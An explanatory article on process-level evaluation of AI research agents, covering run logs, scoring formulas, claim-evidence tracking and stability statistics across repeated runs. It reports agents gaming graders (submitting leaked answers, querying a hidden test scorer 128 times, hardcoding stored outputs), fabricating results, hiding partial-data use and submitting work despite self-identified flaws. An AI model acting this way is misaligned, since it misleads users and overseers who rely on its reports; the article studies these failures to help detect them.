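# Process-level evaluation of AI research agents

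## What a research run is and what to record from it

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan a study, run experiments and write up the results with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final submission. Runs now last hours or days. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave each agent 12 hours to reach a first draft. *AI for Auto-Research*, by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes a system called FARS that ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers.

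People usually judge a run by its final output, using a benchmark score or a grade for the finished paper. Process-level evaluation covers the course of the run: how steadily the work advanced, how fast the agent recovered after a setback or a loss of direction, how long its files stayed inconsistent with one another after a change, and whether it had looked at any evidence when it made a claim. A process metric is a number that describes the course of a run, and computing one requires records logged from that run.

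### The loop and its parts

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven models on 36 long tasks, describes the work as repeated rounds. In each round, the agent proposes a direction, implements the change, observes the result and decides how to proceed. Suppose the task is to improve a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, when some of the labels in its training data are wrong. The agent might propose dropping the most suspicious examples, edit the training script, train and test the classifier, and then keep, repair or abandon the change. Along the way it also produces a plan, a results table, a figure and a draft with an abstract.

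The simplest kind of research run is nicknamed the "Karpathy Loop", after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the agent gets one file it may modify, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Fuller research runs have more stages. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents took 100 tasks through planning, literature retrieval, experiments, analysis, writing and a final check of their own report, with about 92 steps per run. The stages don't always run in order, since an objection at the review stage can send the agent back to its experiments. Kong and colleagues warn that errors spread between stages in the same way if nobody checks for them.

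A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs commands, opens files, returns the output to the model and sets the rules for continuing or stopping. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness also shortens it, typically by replacing the older part with a summary. Developers call this compaction. Fei and colleagues define an agent as one harness plus one model, so a log that names only the model leaves out part of the agent. The harness can also affect results more than the model does. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 100 software-repair tasks in which changing the harness while keeping the model fixed moved the success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points. Changing the model in the same harness moved it by at most 5 points.

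An artifact is any file that the run produces or relies on, such as code, data, a results table, a plan, or a draft. Artifacts depend on each other. If the agent fixes a mistake in its evaluation script, the table it made with the old script is out of date, and so are the figure it drew from the table and the sentence in the abstract that quotes a result from the figure.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the work together with its score. The state is usually saved with Git, a version-control program in which a "commit" stores a snapshot of the files with a message and a time. The score comes from the verifier, a program that the task's designers write and whose test data the agent never sees. The verifier scores the final submission, but it can also score every commit, which gives a curve of scores over the run. Li and colleagues leave a commit off this curve if it changed no task file, its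 edit was administrative, and its message reads like bookkeeping. They keep ambiguous commits and any that changed the score by more than 0.01.

The agent usually has its own script for quick evaluations, and the scores it produces can be quite inaccurate. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the agent tested its model on 50 examples, saw 0.52 against a baseline of 0.48, and spent the next six rounds trying to reproduce or beat that score. A test on the full 541 examples then showed that its training had been making the model worse. To understand such a run, a reader needs the agent's misleading 0.52 as well as the verifier's scores, because the 0.52 explains why the agent continued for six more rounds.

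### How a run gets its final score or grade

Tasks come in different units (accuracy, seconds, megabytes), so benchmarks convert the raw result into a scale from 0 to 1. Two anchors fix the scale. The baseline is the working but mediocre program with which the agent starts, and the reference is a human expert's solution. Write $m$ for the result of the submission, $m_{\text{base}}$ for that of the baseline and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the reference. The score is then

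$$s = \frac{m - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{ref}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. If the starting classifier gets 70% of the test cases right and the expert's gets 80%, a submission at 75% scores 0.5. The same formula works where lower is better, since both differences change sign.

Because the scale cuts off at the bottom, a version of the classifier at 69% and one at 40% both score 0, although the agent would need to make very different repairs. The log should therefore include the raw result alongside the score. It should also include the type of scale, which can vary with the measure. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied Li and colleagues' tasks, uses the linear scale for bounded quality measures and a logarithmic one for speed, on which matching the expert earns only 0.5.

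When a research run produces a paper, human or automated reviewers grade it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated reviewer for The AI Scientist, the team's system for turning an idea into a manuscript. A language model writes five reviews under the guidelines of a major machine-learning conference, scoring soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. It then acts as the area chair, weighing the reviews and accepting or rejecting the paper. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its decisions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.66 (the average of its hit rates on accepted and on rejected papers). Human reviewers reached the same figure in a 2021 consistency experiment. The team also chose the most promising outputs by hand and sent three manuscripts to a conference workshop. One received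 scores of 6, 7 and 6 from human reviewers, which was enough to pass.

However, automated grades depend on the reviewing model and its prompt, so a paper's grade is hard to interpret without knowing both. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares five AI reviewers' scores for 120 conference papers with the official human scores. Under a standard prompt, all five scored the papers higher than the humans did, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on average, but a strict prompt put three of them below the human mean. Two AI reviewers also differed on Fujimura's five finished papers, giving them averages of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10.

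### What to log

A reviewer who has only the paper can reconstruct little of the run behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI auditor on four kinds of methodological fault. The auditor performed close to chance with the paper alone and far better with the logs and code. But developers tend not to release logs. Of the 24 working systems in Ding and colleagues' survey, 83% have public code, but only 38% provide the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

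For a run to be measurable afterwards, its log should hold at least the following:

- the assigned research question, the plan, and every later message from a human;
- one commit per iteration, with the change and the hypothesis behind it;
- a timestamp on every entry;
- each command with its output, errors included, and the versions of the model, the harness and the installed software;
- which artifact the agent derived from which, and from which version of it;
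- each claim, with the time at which the agent first wrote it;
- each piece of evidence the agent opened, and when.

Much of this takes little extra work to record. Li and colleagues added only a record-keeping instruction to their tasks. The agent has to commit before each main experiment, with a message that names the change and the hypothesis. It also copies every trained model into a timestamped folder and keeps a journal of the commands, the observed result and the next decision. Because the agent commits the hypothesis before the experiment, it can't have invented that hypothesis to fit the result. Fujimura has the same rule for plans.

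Li and colleagues also forbid the agent to reset or rewrite its history. A simple loop often handles a failed change by resetting the files to the commit before it, which removes the failure from the branch. Almost every run then looks like steady progress, and evaluators can't measure how the agent recovered from setbacks. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026), a record system modelled on Git, keeps failed, cancelled and contradictory attempts in the history and makes every correction a new entry linked to the one it replaces. Luo points out, however, that no such system can bring back an event that nobody recorded.

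Li and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their exported data did not include every build file from every commit, and after removing the bookkeeping commits they had to recompute one of their process scores for 139 runs. Replaying the transcript reproduced the stored score for 117 of them. For the other 22, they worked out which number of checkpoints could have produced the stored, rounded score. Four runs had more than one possible number.

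The reliability of a log depends partly on who writes it. Fujimura's agents kept their own records, and in three of the five runs those records contained timing errors. After a compaction, the agent mistook an old message it had already handled for a new one and gave itself extra time, at most 260 seconds. That is a small error in 12 hours, but any measure of delay depends on these times. Fujimura took all times from the records of a second agent that managed the sessions.

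Brueckner and colleagues prevent the agent from writing its own log. In K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant, the application records each of the agent's actions as one line in a file that the agent has no tool to write to. Each line lists the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read and wrote. Every file gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if a single character does. By comparing fingerprints, the application can check whether the version of a figure that a note cites matches the one now in the folder, and mark the figure as current, stale or unverified.

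Even an application that records the run from outside the agent can't always determine which step changed a file. When the agent runs an analysis script, the application can only compare the folder before and after. It labels the link between step and file "observed", or "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have caused the change. If the only evidence for a link is the model's own statement, the label is "declared". Anyone who computes a delay from these links should probably report how many were inferred or declared. The log also does not yet capture the software environment, as Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge.

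The agent's journal is still needed alongside an observed log. File changes can show that the agent spent two hours on something other than its question, but only its own words can show when it noticed. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research in quantitative finance, lists in a table the records that different metrics use. Counts of failed engineering checks come directly from the check logs. For whether the research goal drifted after a compaction, an annotator reads the session records and applies written rules. The log therefore has to keep the text itself, not just a tally of events.

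### Logging claims as objects of their own

Claims are the hardest item on the list to record. A draft might include the sentence "accuracy rises by four points", but an ordinary log doesn't link that sentence to the command output containing the number. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by this gap. Existing tools record model and tool calls in order, with timings, which helps developers debug the system, but scientists want to know which evidence supports a claim and who checked it.

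A proposal from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States treats each claim as an artifact with an identifier, like a dataset or a program. This adds a few linked records to the log. One holds the claim's text and the draft it came from. Another, the evidence binding, gives the piece of evidence, the place in it, the value found there and how that value bears on the claim. A checker, which may be a script, a model or a person, adds a verdict: supported, unsupported, contradicted or in need of human review. Each verdict includes the checker's name and version, and later verdicts do not overwrite earlier ones.

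Yin and colleagues trace a made-up number through this scheme. A draft contains the figure 87.4. An extraction step turns the sentence into claim 23 and links it to the metrics file of experiment 7. The checker finds 84.7 in that file and records a failure. A reviewer can then find the claim by searching for failed verdicts instead of reading through hundreds of model calls. The scheme also records where a sentence came from separately from the evidence for it, while a generic "depends on" link would blur the two. For example, a sentence in draft five may come from one in draft four, which is no evidence that it is true.

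Agent-native research artifacts, the format that *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on, record more detail about each claim: the statement, the conditions under which it applies, what would disprove it, its current status, the supporting experiments and the related claims. *From Prose to Properties* adds a check that a computer can run to decide whether the evidence passes.

The Argonne paper is a proposal and contains no experiment. It describes the test that would be needed, in which reviewers look for unsupported claims with and without such a trace, and acknowledges that how small a claim should be to get its own record is still unsettled. The minimum fields for an evidence binding don't include a time, so the time the agent opened the source has to come from the log. If a program extracts the claims only after the draft is finished, they all appear to date from the end of the run,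 so the first commit containing the sentence gives a better date for each claim. Even then, the log shows only that the agent opened a file, and the checker has to judge whether the agent took in its contents.

### An example run

The run below is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand. An agent has 12 hours to improve a classifier under label noise and write a report on the result. The verifier scored eight checkpoints, which are listed in order without clock times because Li and colleagues, among others, measure recovery in checkpoints.

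| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Everything else in the log has a time, in hours and minutes from the start. The letters A, B and C stand for three claims in the agent's report.

| Time | Event | Where the log shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | The agent opens the evidence for claim A | File-access record |
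| 3:00 | It writes claim A | Claim record |
| 4:00 | It writes claim B without having opened the evidence | Claim record, file-access record |
| 5:00 | It fixes an error in its evaluation script; the results table, the figure, the abstract and the plan file still reflect the old version | Commit, derivation links |
| 5:40 | It updates the results table | Commit |
| 6:00 | It writes claim C, a citation, without having opened the source | Claim record, file-access record |
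| 6:00 | It starts to work on training speed instead of the research question | Commits, commands |
| 7:00 | It updates the figure | Commit |
| 7:30 | It notes that it has left the research question | Journal |
| 8:15 | It returns to the research question | Commits, commands |
| 9:00 | It opens the evidence for claim B | File-access record |
| 10:30 | It updates the abstract | Commit |
| 12:00 | The run ends; the plan file still reflects the old script, and the agent has never opened the source for claim C | Final state of the files, file-access record |

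The script that the agent fixes at 5:00 is its own tool for quick tests. The verifier does not use it, so the error affected only the numbers that the agent copied into its own files, not the scores in the first table.

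## Failures that final scores and paper grades do not show

The example run ended with a score of 0.58. Another agent could get the same score while sticking to its research question, keeping every file up to date and checking every claim. An end-state grade, meaning a score or grade for what the agent hands in, can hide the difference between a sound run and an unsound one. It can also miss a failure that leaves no trace in the report. When a run fails outright, the grade usually doesn't show where it went wrong.

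### Unsound runs with good scores

The clearest numbers come from software repair, where many agents have attempted the same tasks. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. In 1,136 of those runs, the fix passed the project's tests.

To judge how a run got there, they label each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. They then merge other passing runs on the same task into a branching map of routes that worked, and compare the run with the map. The quality score is

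$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

where every term goes from 0 to 100. $C$ is the share of the closest successful route that the run covers. $H$ is coherence, which falls when the agent backtracks or retries blindly. $S$ is the share of that route's kinds of step that occur in the run at all, $W$ measures whether they come in a similar order, and $A$ measures how well the individual steps match the map. $O$ is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run with a score below 47 a "lucky pass". Since $O$ gives every passing run 10 points, the other terms of a lucky pass add up to less than 37.

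By this measure, 122 of the passing runs (10.7%) were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. All eight models changed rank when Sahoo and colleagues ordered them by quality instead of pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to sixth. GPT-4o rose from eighth to third, but it solved the fewest tasks, and its rise may partly reflect which tasks it solved.

The 122 lucky passes range from probably defective fixes to valid work. In 41, the agent made a partial fix and the tests missed the gap, so the product is probably defective. In 42, the agent kept trying similar edits until one worked, which wastes computing time and could do damage where actions are hard to undo. Another 19 were short runs without any verification, and five explored far too much. The remaining 15 took an unusual but valid route, so their low quality scores are wrong.

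Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned nearly equal final scores on research tasks through quite different processes. Grades for whole papers have a related problem. In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) compared their own system of the same name with two others that write machine-learning papers. Each system worked on the same ten tasks with each of three Claude models. Four AI judges with access to the code, result files and logs graded every paper from 1 to 10 and flagged hallucinations, such as faked results, invented methods and nonexistent citations. Human evaluators checked 270 of the flags and confirmed 75%. To estimate the real number of hallucinations, Woo and colleagues multiplied each system's number of flags by the share confirmed for that system. The grades below are averages over the three models.

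| System | Overall grade | Estimated hallucinations | Papers based on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouRA | 4.57 | 317 | 27 of 30 |
| AI Scientist V2 | 3.93 | 298 | 17 of 30 |
| MLR-Agent | 3.71 | 429 | 11 of 30 |

The grades of AI Scientist V2 and MLR-Agent differ by only 0.2 points, but their hallucination counts differ by 131. YouRA leads AI Scientist V2 by three times as much in grade, yet their hallucination counts do not differ significantly (the 95% interval for the difference goes from 45 fewer to 86 more). The grade is thus a poor guide to how much of a paper the agent made up. Woo and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that YouRA's higher grade does not come from more fabrication, and their data support that too. But the correction only removes false alarms, so all three counts omit any hallucinations that the AI judges missed.

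### Failures that leave no trace in the report

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes an experiment in which the papers would have misled almost any reader. The researchers gave Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 a classification dataset and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a classifier that learned the true rule should score about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. The code showed that it had used only part of the data or generated its own dataset. Some of its papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

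A second experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. The researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test results and left the rest unchanged. Before the reversal, AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results. After the reversal gave that candidate the best test results, the system chose it in 49% of 200 trials. A system that selects on test results will tend to report inflated ones, and readers cannot detect this from a paper that presents only the selected experiment.

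For each of the four faults, the AI auditor mentioned earlier checked 200 such projects, half of which had the fault. Its accuracy was 51.4% when given only the paper, where guessing would give 50%, and 74.0% when also given the logs and code. The gain was largest for leakage of test data into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

Even with everything available, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects. The test may also overstate how much the logs help. Some faults were rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted them in the code and edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that the evidence was there.

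Graders can miss outright fabrication in the same way. AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' collection of 800 runs, includes a DeepSeek run on two historical texts. Its report described a robustness check in which the agent had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other, but the code contained no such catalogue. The automated grader did not compare the report with the code and gave the run a perfect 1.0.

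### Zeros that do not locate the failure

Several runs in AutoResearchEval scored zero for different reasons. One agent did competent work on a chemistry problem but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file, so the grading program couldn't read it. Another stopped after about 65 seconds with a hypothesis and no experiment, and waited for instructions. A third needed to estimate a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, but simulated its patients without a time dimension. A fourth scored zero because the grading model was offline.

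*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a study of agents that infer laws in synthetic universes, separates three kinds of failure. A scientific failure is a complete, readable answer that is wrong. A representation failure is an answer that the grading program can't interpret, and an infrastructure failure is a run that breaks off before there is an answer. Only scientific failures count as evidence about the agent's reasoning, though the other two still count against the reliability of the whole system. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of 93 tasks in reproducing published science, separates failures only partly. It scores a missing submission as zero but reports separately how often each model refused a task.

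Scores above zero can be just as uninformative. In one AutoResearchEval run on weather forecasting, the agent corrected the shape of an array in one half of a formula but not the other. Every forecast error it calculated was therefore 1.41 times too large, and it reported 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9 for the quantity the task asked for. Its comparisons between forecasting models were unaffected, because the same factor applied to all of them. The run scored 0.28, and a reader can't tell from that score whether the study had one wrong index or was worthless.

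### What Fei and colleagues found in 800 runs

Fei and colleagues, most of them at the company Prentis AI, built their 100 tasks from published research in seven fields. Seventy of the tasks are open-ended. In these, the agent receives the state of knowledge and an unresolved problem, but not the method or the answer, and its environment gives no feedback on its progress. The other 30 tasks have a measurable target. Eight combinations of harness and model each attempted every task once, with a limit of four hours per run.

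Experts read complete runs, including code and data files, and wrote down every failure they saw. They regrouped these failures until further reading produced nothing new, which left 45 patterns. Each pattern has a root cause, and most also belong to a stage of the research. Of the failures recorded in the 800 runs, 33.5% concerned scientific integrity (such as shortcuts and overclaiming), 31.0% were mismatches between claims and evidence, 27.6% involved shallow reasoning, and 7.9% were engineering failures.

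The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a severe flaw when reviewing its own work and submitted the work without fixing it. In a study of energy forecasting, for example, an agent reported in its abstract that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. Agents overclaimed in 78.1% of runs, drew conclusions that did not follow from the method in 77.5%, and wrote code that differed from the described method in 72.1%.

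Eight patterns don't belong to any one stage. Each agent ran 100 tasks, and the last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the eight agents.

| Cross-stage pattern | What the agent does | Share of all runs | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the wrong reason | Reaches the target through a bug, leaked data or luck | 43.8% | 26–53% |
| Lack of scepticism | Accepts tool outputs and intermediate results without question | 39.4% | 24–49% |
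| Teleological reasoning | Bends the design and analysis to fit a predetermined outcome | 39.2% | 19–55% |
| Delivery failure | Hands in broken scripts or unreadable files | 25.1% | 8–54% |
| Cascading error | Lets a small early mistake spoil later work | 23.8% | 14–36% |
| Anchoring | Persists with an approach that has reached a dead end | 20.2% | 11–28% |
| Goal drift | Gradually strays from the original objective | 7.8% | 2–21% |
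| Honest but hollow | Writes a candid, well-formed paper without real substance | 7.8% | 2–29% |

Fei and colleagues found that goal drift was rare because most agents with the wrong goal had it from the start. In 68.1% of runs, the agent chose a metric that did not reflect the research objective. A measure of drift would miss those runs because the agent's goal never changed.

People could not annotate 800 runs at this depth, so the team built a judge from Claude Opus 5. It receives the log, code, data files and report, can rerun small calculations, and has to support each issue with something checkable, such as a line number or an exact value. The team compared its labels with those of three experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa:

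$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the 45 individual patterns, the judge reached a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 when the same model saw only the transcript. The judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 63.5% from the transcript alone. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 among themselves.

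Fei and colleagues take the gap between 0.53 and 0.75 as evidence that a judge needs the artifacts. That is plausible, but the weaker judge also lacked a structured rubric and had to answer in a single call, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the artifacts. The experts had refined the 45 categories on the same 50 runs, which probably inflates both kappas somewhat.

The failure rates are probably too high. The judge is instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct issues in a run, and a checking program normally rejects an analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the next attempt must list at least five more. Shorter analyses are allowed for runs that broke down early, but under this quota a sound run can hardly avoid being marked with failures. The average run was marked with 16 of the 45 patterns. The rate for the most common pattern also calls for some caution, because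 it belongs to the shallow-reasoning group, where experts find it hardest to agree. Fei and colleagues say they have less confidence in that group's rates.

### Is the model or the harness at fault?

Fei and colleagues argue that most of these failures occur because current agents lack a "metacognitive loop". The agents don't reliably check their output against the evidence, revise it when it fails, or question how they arrived at it. The researchers attribute this deficit to the model because the same patterns appear in all eight combinations of harness and model. They leave open whether a better harness could make up for it.

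The study's design doesn't support that step. Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness would require running the same model in different harnesses. The paper describes this comparison as part of its method, but none of the models in its eight agents ran in more than one harness. Six models ran only in Claude Code, GPT-5-mini only in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash only in Gemini CLI. The six in Claude Code do show that the model matters for some failures. Opus 4.8 fabricated results in 3 runs and had delivery failures in 8, while Qwen3.7-Max fabricated results in 36 and had delivery failures in 54.

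A failure common to all eight agents could also come from something else they share, such as their instructions. In the final stage, the instructions tell the agent to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, add a review that names the weakest point, and copy this into the results file. They ask for an honestly hedged conclusion if the evidence is weak, but they never tell the agent to repair the report. An agent that names a flaw but leaves the report unchanged has therefore done most of what it was told to do. Adding a sentence that tells the agent to make the repair might lower the 82.5% considerably, but nobody has tested this on these tasks. Fei and colleagues note that a harness could reject a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim.

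They think a harness is less likely to help when an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, because the log then contains no alternative to compare with the first. A harness can still at least ask for alternatives. The prompt in this study did so, and the judge still found agents stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses in 23.0% of runs. This is perhaps better evidence for a limit in the models than the unrepaired reviews are.

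The strongest evidence for blaming the model rather than the harness comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). The study ran three models in each of two harnesses, for more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. In its statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. In 68% of the logs, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that work on harnesses alone can't repair these failures.

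However, their three models differed widely in ability, while both harnesses were simple loops that call tools and return the output. This selection would tend to produce a large effect for the model and a small one for the harness. Neither harness forced the agent to act on contrary evidence, so a harness that did might still help.

Woo and colleagues' results, however, suggest that the harness matters too. With the same three Claude models, 11 of 30 papers from one system were based on real data, compared with 27 of 30 from another. Those systems also differed in their tools and computing budgets, so removing one part of YouRA at a time is a cleaner test. YouRA keeps a shared file of hypotheses, results and failures that every stage reads. When Woo and colleagues replaced it with short summaries, the average grade fell from 4.20 to 2.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.05 to 4.10 with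 Sonnet 4.6. Grades are an imperfect measure, as the hallucination counts showed, but the models were the same in both conditions. These results and the software-repair test that Brueckner and colleagues cite make it hard to blame the model alone. The evidence supports the narrower claim that current models often fail to act on their own criticism when the harness doesn't require it.

### When the final result is enough

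The most obvious advantage of end-state grading is that it takes less time and computation, since a verifier only has to run a program on the submission. In AutoResearchEval, the judge had 90 minutes for each run, or up to three and a half hours if it needed to repeat calculations. The runs themselves were limited to four hours. Scoring in AgentLens takes much less computation because it follows fixed rules and needs no language model. But it requires at least five passing runs of the same task, which excluded 13 of the original 60 tasks. A new research question would have no such runs to compare with.

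A verifier's result also doesn't depend on which route the agent took. The quality score does, because it compares each run with earlier successes. It therefore marks down agents that found a different way, as it did with the 15 valid but unusual repairs among the lucky passes. This is a minor problem in bug fixing, but it would be a serious bias in research, where the aim may be to find a new approach.

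Often the result is all the user wants. Someone who needs a faster program has little reason to care how many attempts the agent abandoned. Formal proofs are the extreme case, because a theorem holds if a sound proof checker accepts its proof, regardless of how the agent found the proof.

These arguments hold only if the verifier measures what the user wants and the agent has no access to the answers. *PAPERBENCHX* tries to meet both conditions. The agent sees neither the grading rubric nor the reference solution, and the graders rerun every submission in a clean environment before scoring it.

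AutoResearchEval shows how easily agents can exploit leaked answers and graders on tasks with measurable targets. In one task, the agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from data. The task's documentation included the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula and never opened the training data. In another, the test data were hidden, but the scoring service allowed unlimited queries. The agent called it 128 times and kept the thresholds that scored best on the hidden test. A third agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default and ran the real search only when an option was turned on, which the grader never did. A clean rerun would not have exposed this, because the program would have returned the same stored answer. Fei and colleagues recorded this kind of failure, which they call grader-fitting and data leakage, in 81 of the 800 runs.

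Most open-ended research has no such verifier, and a language model grades the agent's account of its work instead. One Opus 4.8 run reported an energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol against a control of exactly 0.0. In its review, the agent wrote that its sampling setup forced the control to be zero and that one random seed had given the wrong sign, but it kept the claim. This admission was in the file that the automated grader reads, and the run still scored 1.0.

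In research, it is also less clear that the user wants only the answer. A scientific claim is useful largely because people can apply it to cases nobody has tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that reach correct answers through wrong mechanisms, argues that an agent with the wrong mechanism can't predict where its claim stops working. Someone applying the claim under new conditions therefore needs to know how the agent arrived at it, even if the original answer was right.

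## Measuring stability across repeated runs

"Stability" has two meanings for research agents. An agent is stable across repeats if it gets similar results each time it attempts the same task. A single run is stable if the quality of the work doesn't decline as the run gets longer. An agent can have one kind of stability without the other. For example, it might drift from its research question after six hours in every run and always finish with the same mediocre score.

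Measuring stability across repeated runs requires several runs, but only their final scores. Stability within a single run can be measured from that run's full log, by tracking recovery, goal drift, repair delays and the timing of evidence. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) connects the two kinds of stability by measuring how repeatability falls as tasks take longer.

### Five numbers for the same three runs

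Suppose an agent attempts the label-noise task three times and gets final scores of 0.58 (the example run), 0.58 and 0.31. For $k$ runs with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the two most common summaries are

$$\text{avg@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{best@}k = \max(s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

Here avg@3 is 0.49 and best@3 is 0.58, which leaves a gap of 0.09. Both use final scores only, so the 0.66 that the example run reached at its seventh checkpoint doesn't count. The sample standard deviation measures the spread:

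$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(s_i - \text{avg@}k\right)^2}$$

The three scores differ from their mean by 0.09, 0.09 and −0.18, so the SD is $\sqrt{0.0486/2} \approx 0.16$.

The fifth number, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that $k$ runs all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced it for work that an agent has to get right every time. It requires a pass mark, say 0.5. If $c$ of $n$ runs reach the mark, the estimate is

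$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The chance that $k$ runs all pass can be estimated as the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run passed. If two of three runs passed, only one of the three possible pairs consists of two passes, so the estimate for two runs is 1/3. Squaring the pass rate of 2/3 would give 4/9, but this method overestimates on average. The optimistic counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs passes. Its estimate for two runs is 1, because every pair includes at least one pass.

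An avg@k of 0.49 could come from three runs at 0.49 or from three very different scores. best@k rises with the number of attempts and favours erratic agents. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the more erratic of two agents with equal averages will usually have the higher best@3. The gap between best@k and avg@k is therefore largely another measure of spread.

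best@k can also reward cheating. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of a harness and a model 52 times each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Picking the best of three runs did reliably give a better program, provided that someone rejected the rule-breakers first.

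The SD doesn't distinguish steady success from steady failure, since an agent that always scores 0 has an SD of 0. pass^k depends heavily on the pass mark. In the example, a mark of 0.3 would raise the estimate for two runs from 1/3 to 1, and a mark of 0.6 would lower it to 0.

### How little three runs can establish

With three scores and an SD of 0.16, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true average runs from 0.10 to 0.88, even assuming the scores are normally distributed. Two passes out of three are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Three passes out of three would also be weak evidence, because an agent that passes half the time will get that result in one case out of eight. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for operations research, accordingly presents its SDs from three runs as descriptive statistics, not as confidence intervals.

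Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had enough repeats to check how often small comparisons go wrong. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The averages of the six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other, while a typical pairing had an SD of 0.0107 across its own runs. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. To plan a better comparison, they use a standard approximation for the number of runs each agent needs:

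$$n \approx \frac{16\,\text{SD}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected, and the formula gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. By this rule, detecting the harness differences that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each harness. For the label-noise task, with an SD of 0.16 and a difference of 0.10 between two agents, it would take 39 runs of each agent, or 468 hours per agent at 12 hours per run.

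Benchmarks get around this by averaging over many tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, gives the standard error of an average over $N$ tasks as

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{SD}_i^2}{n_i}}$$

where task $i$ has $n_i$ runs. One system's average rose from 0.505 to 0.509 after it had modified itself, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004, so the gain could easily be chance. The formula covers only the luck of individual runs. A different selection of tasks could still change the ranking.

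### AutoLab: 36 tasks, three runs each

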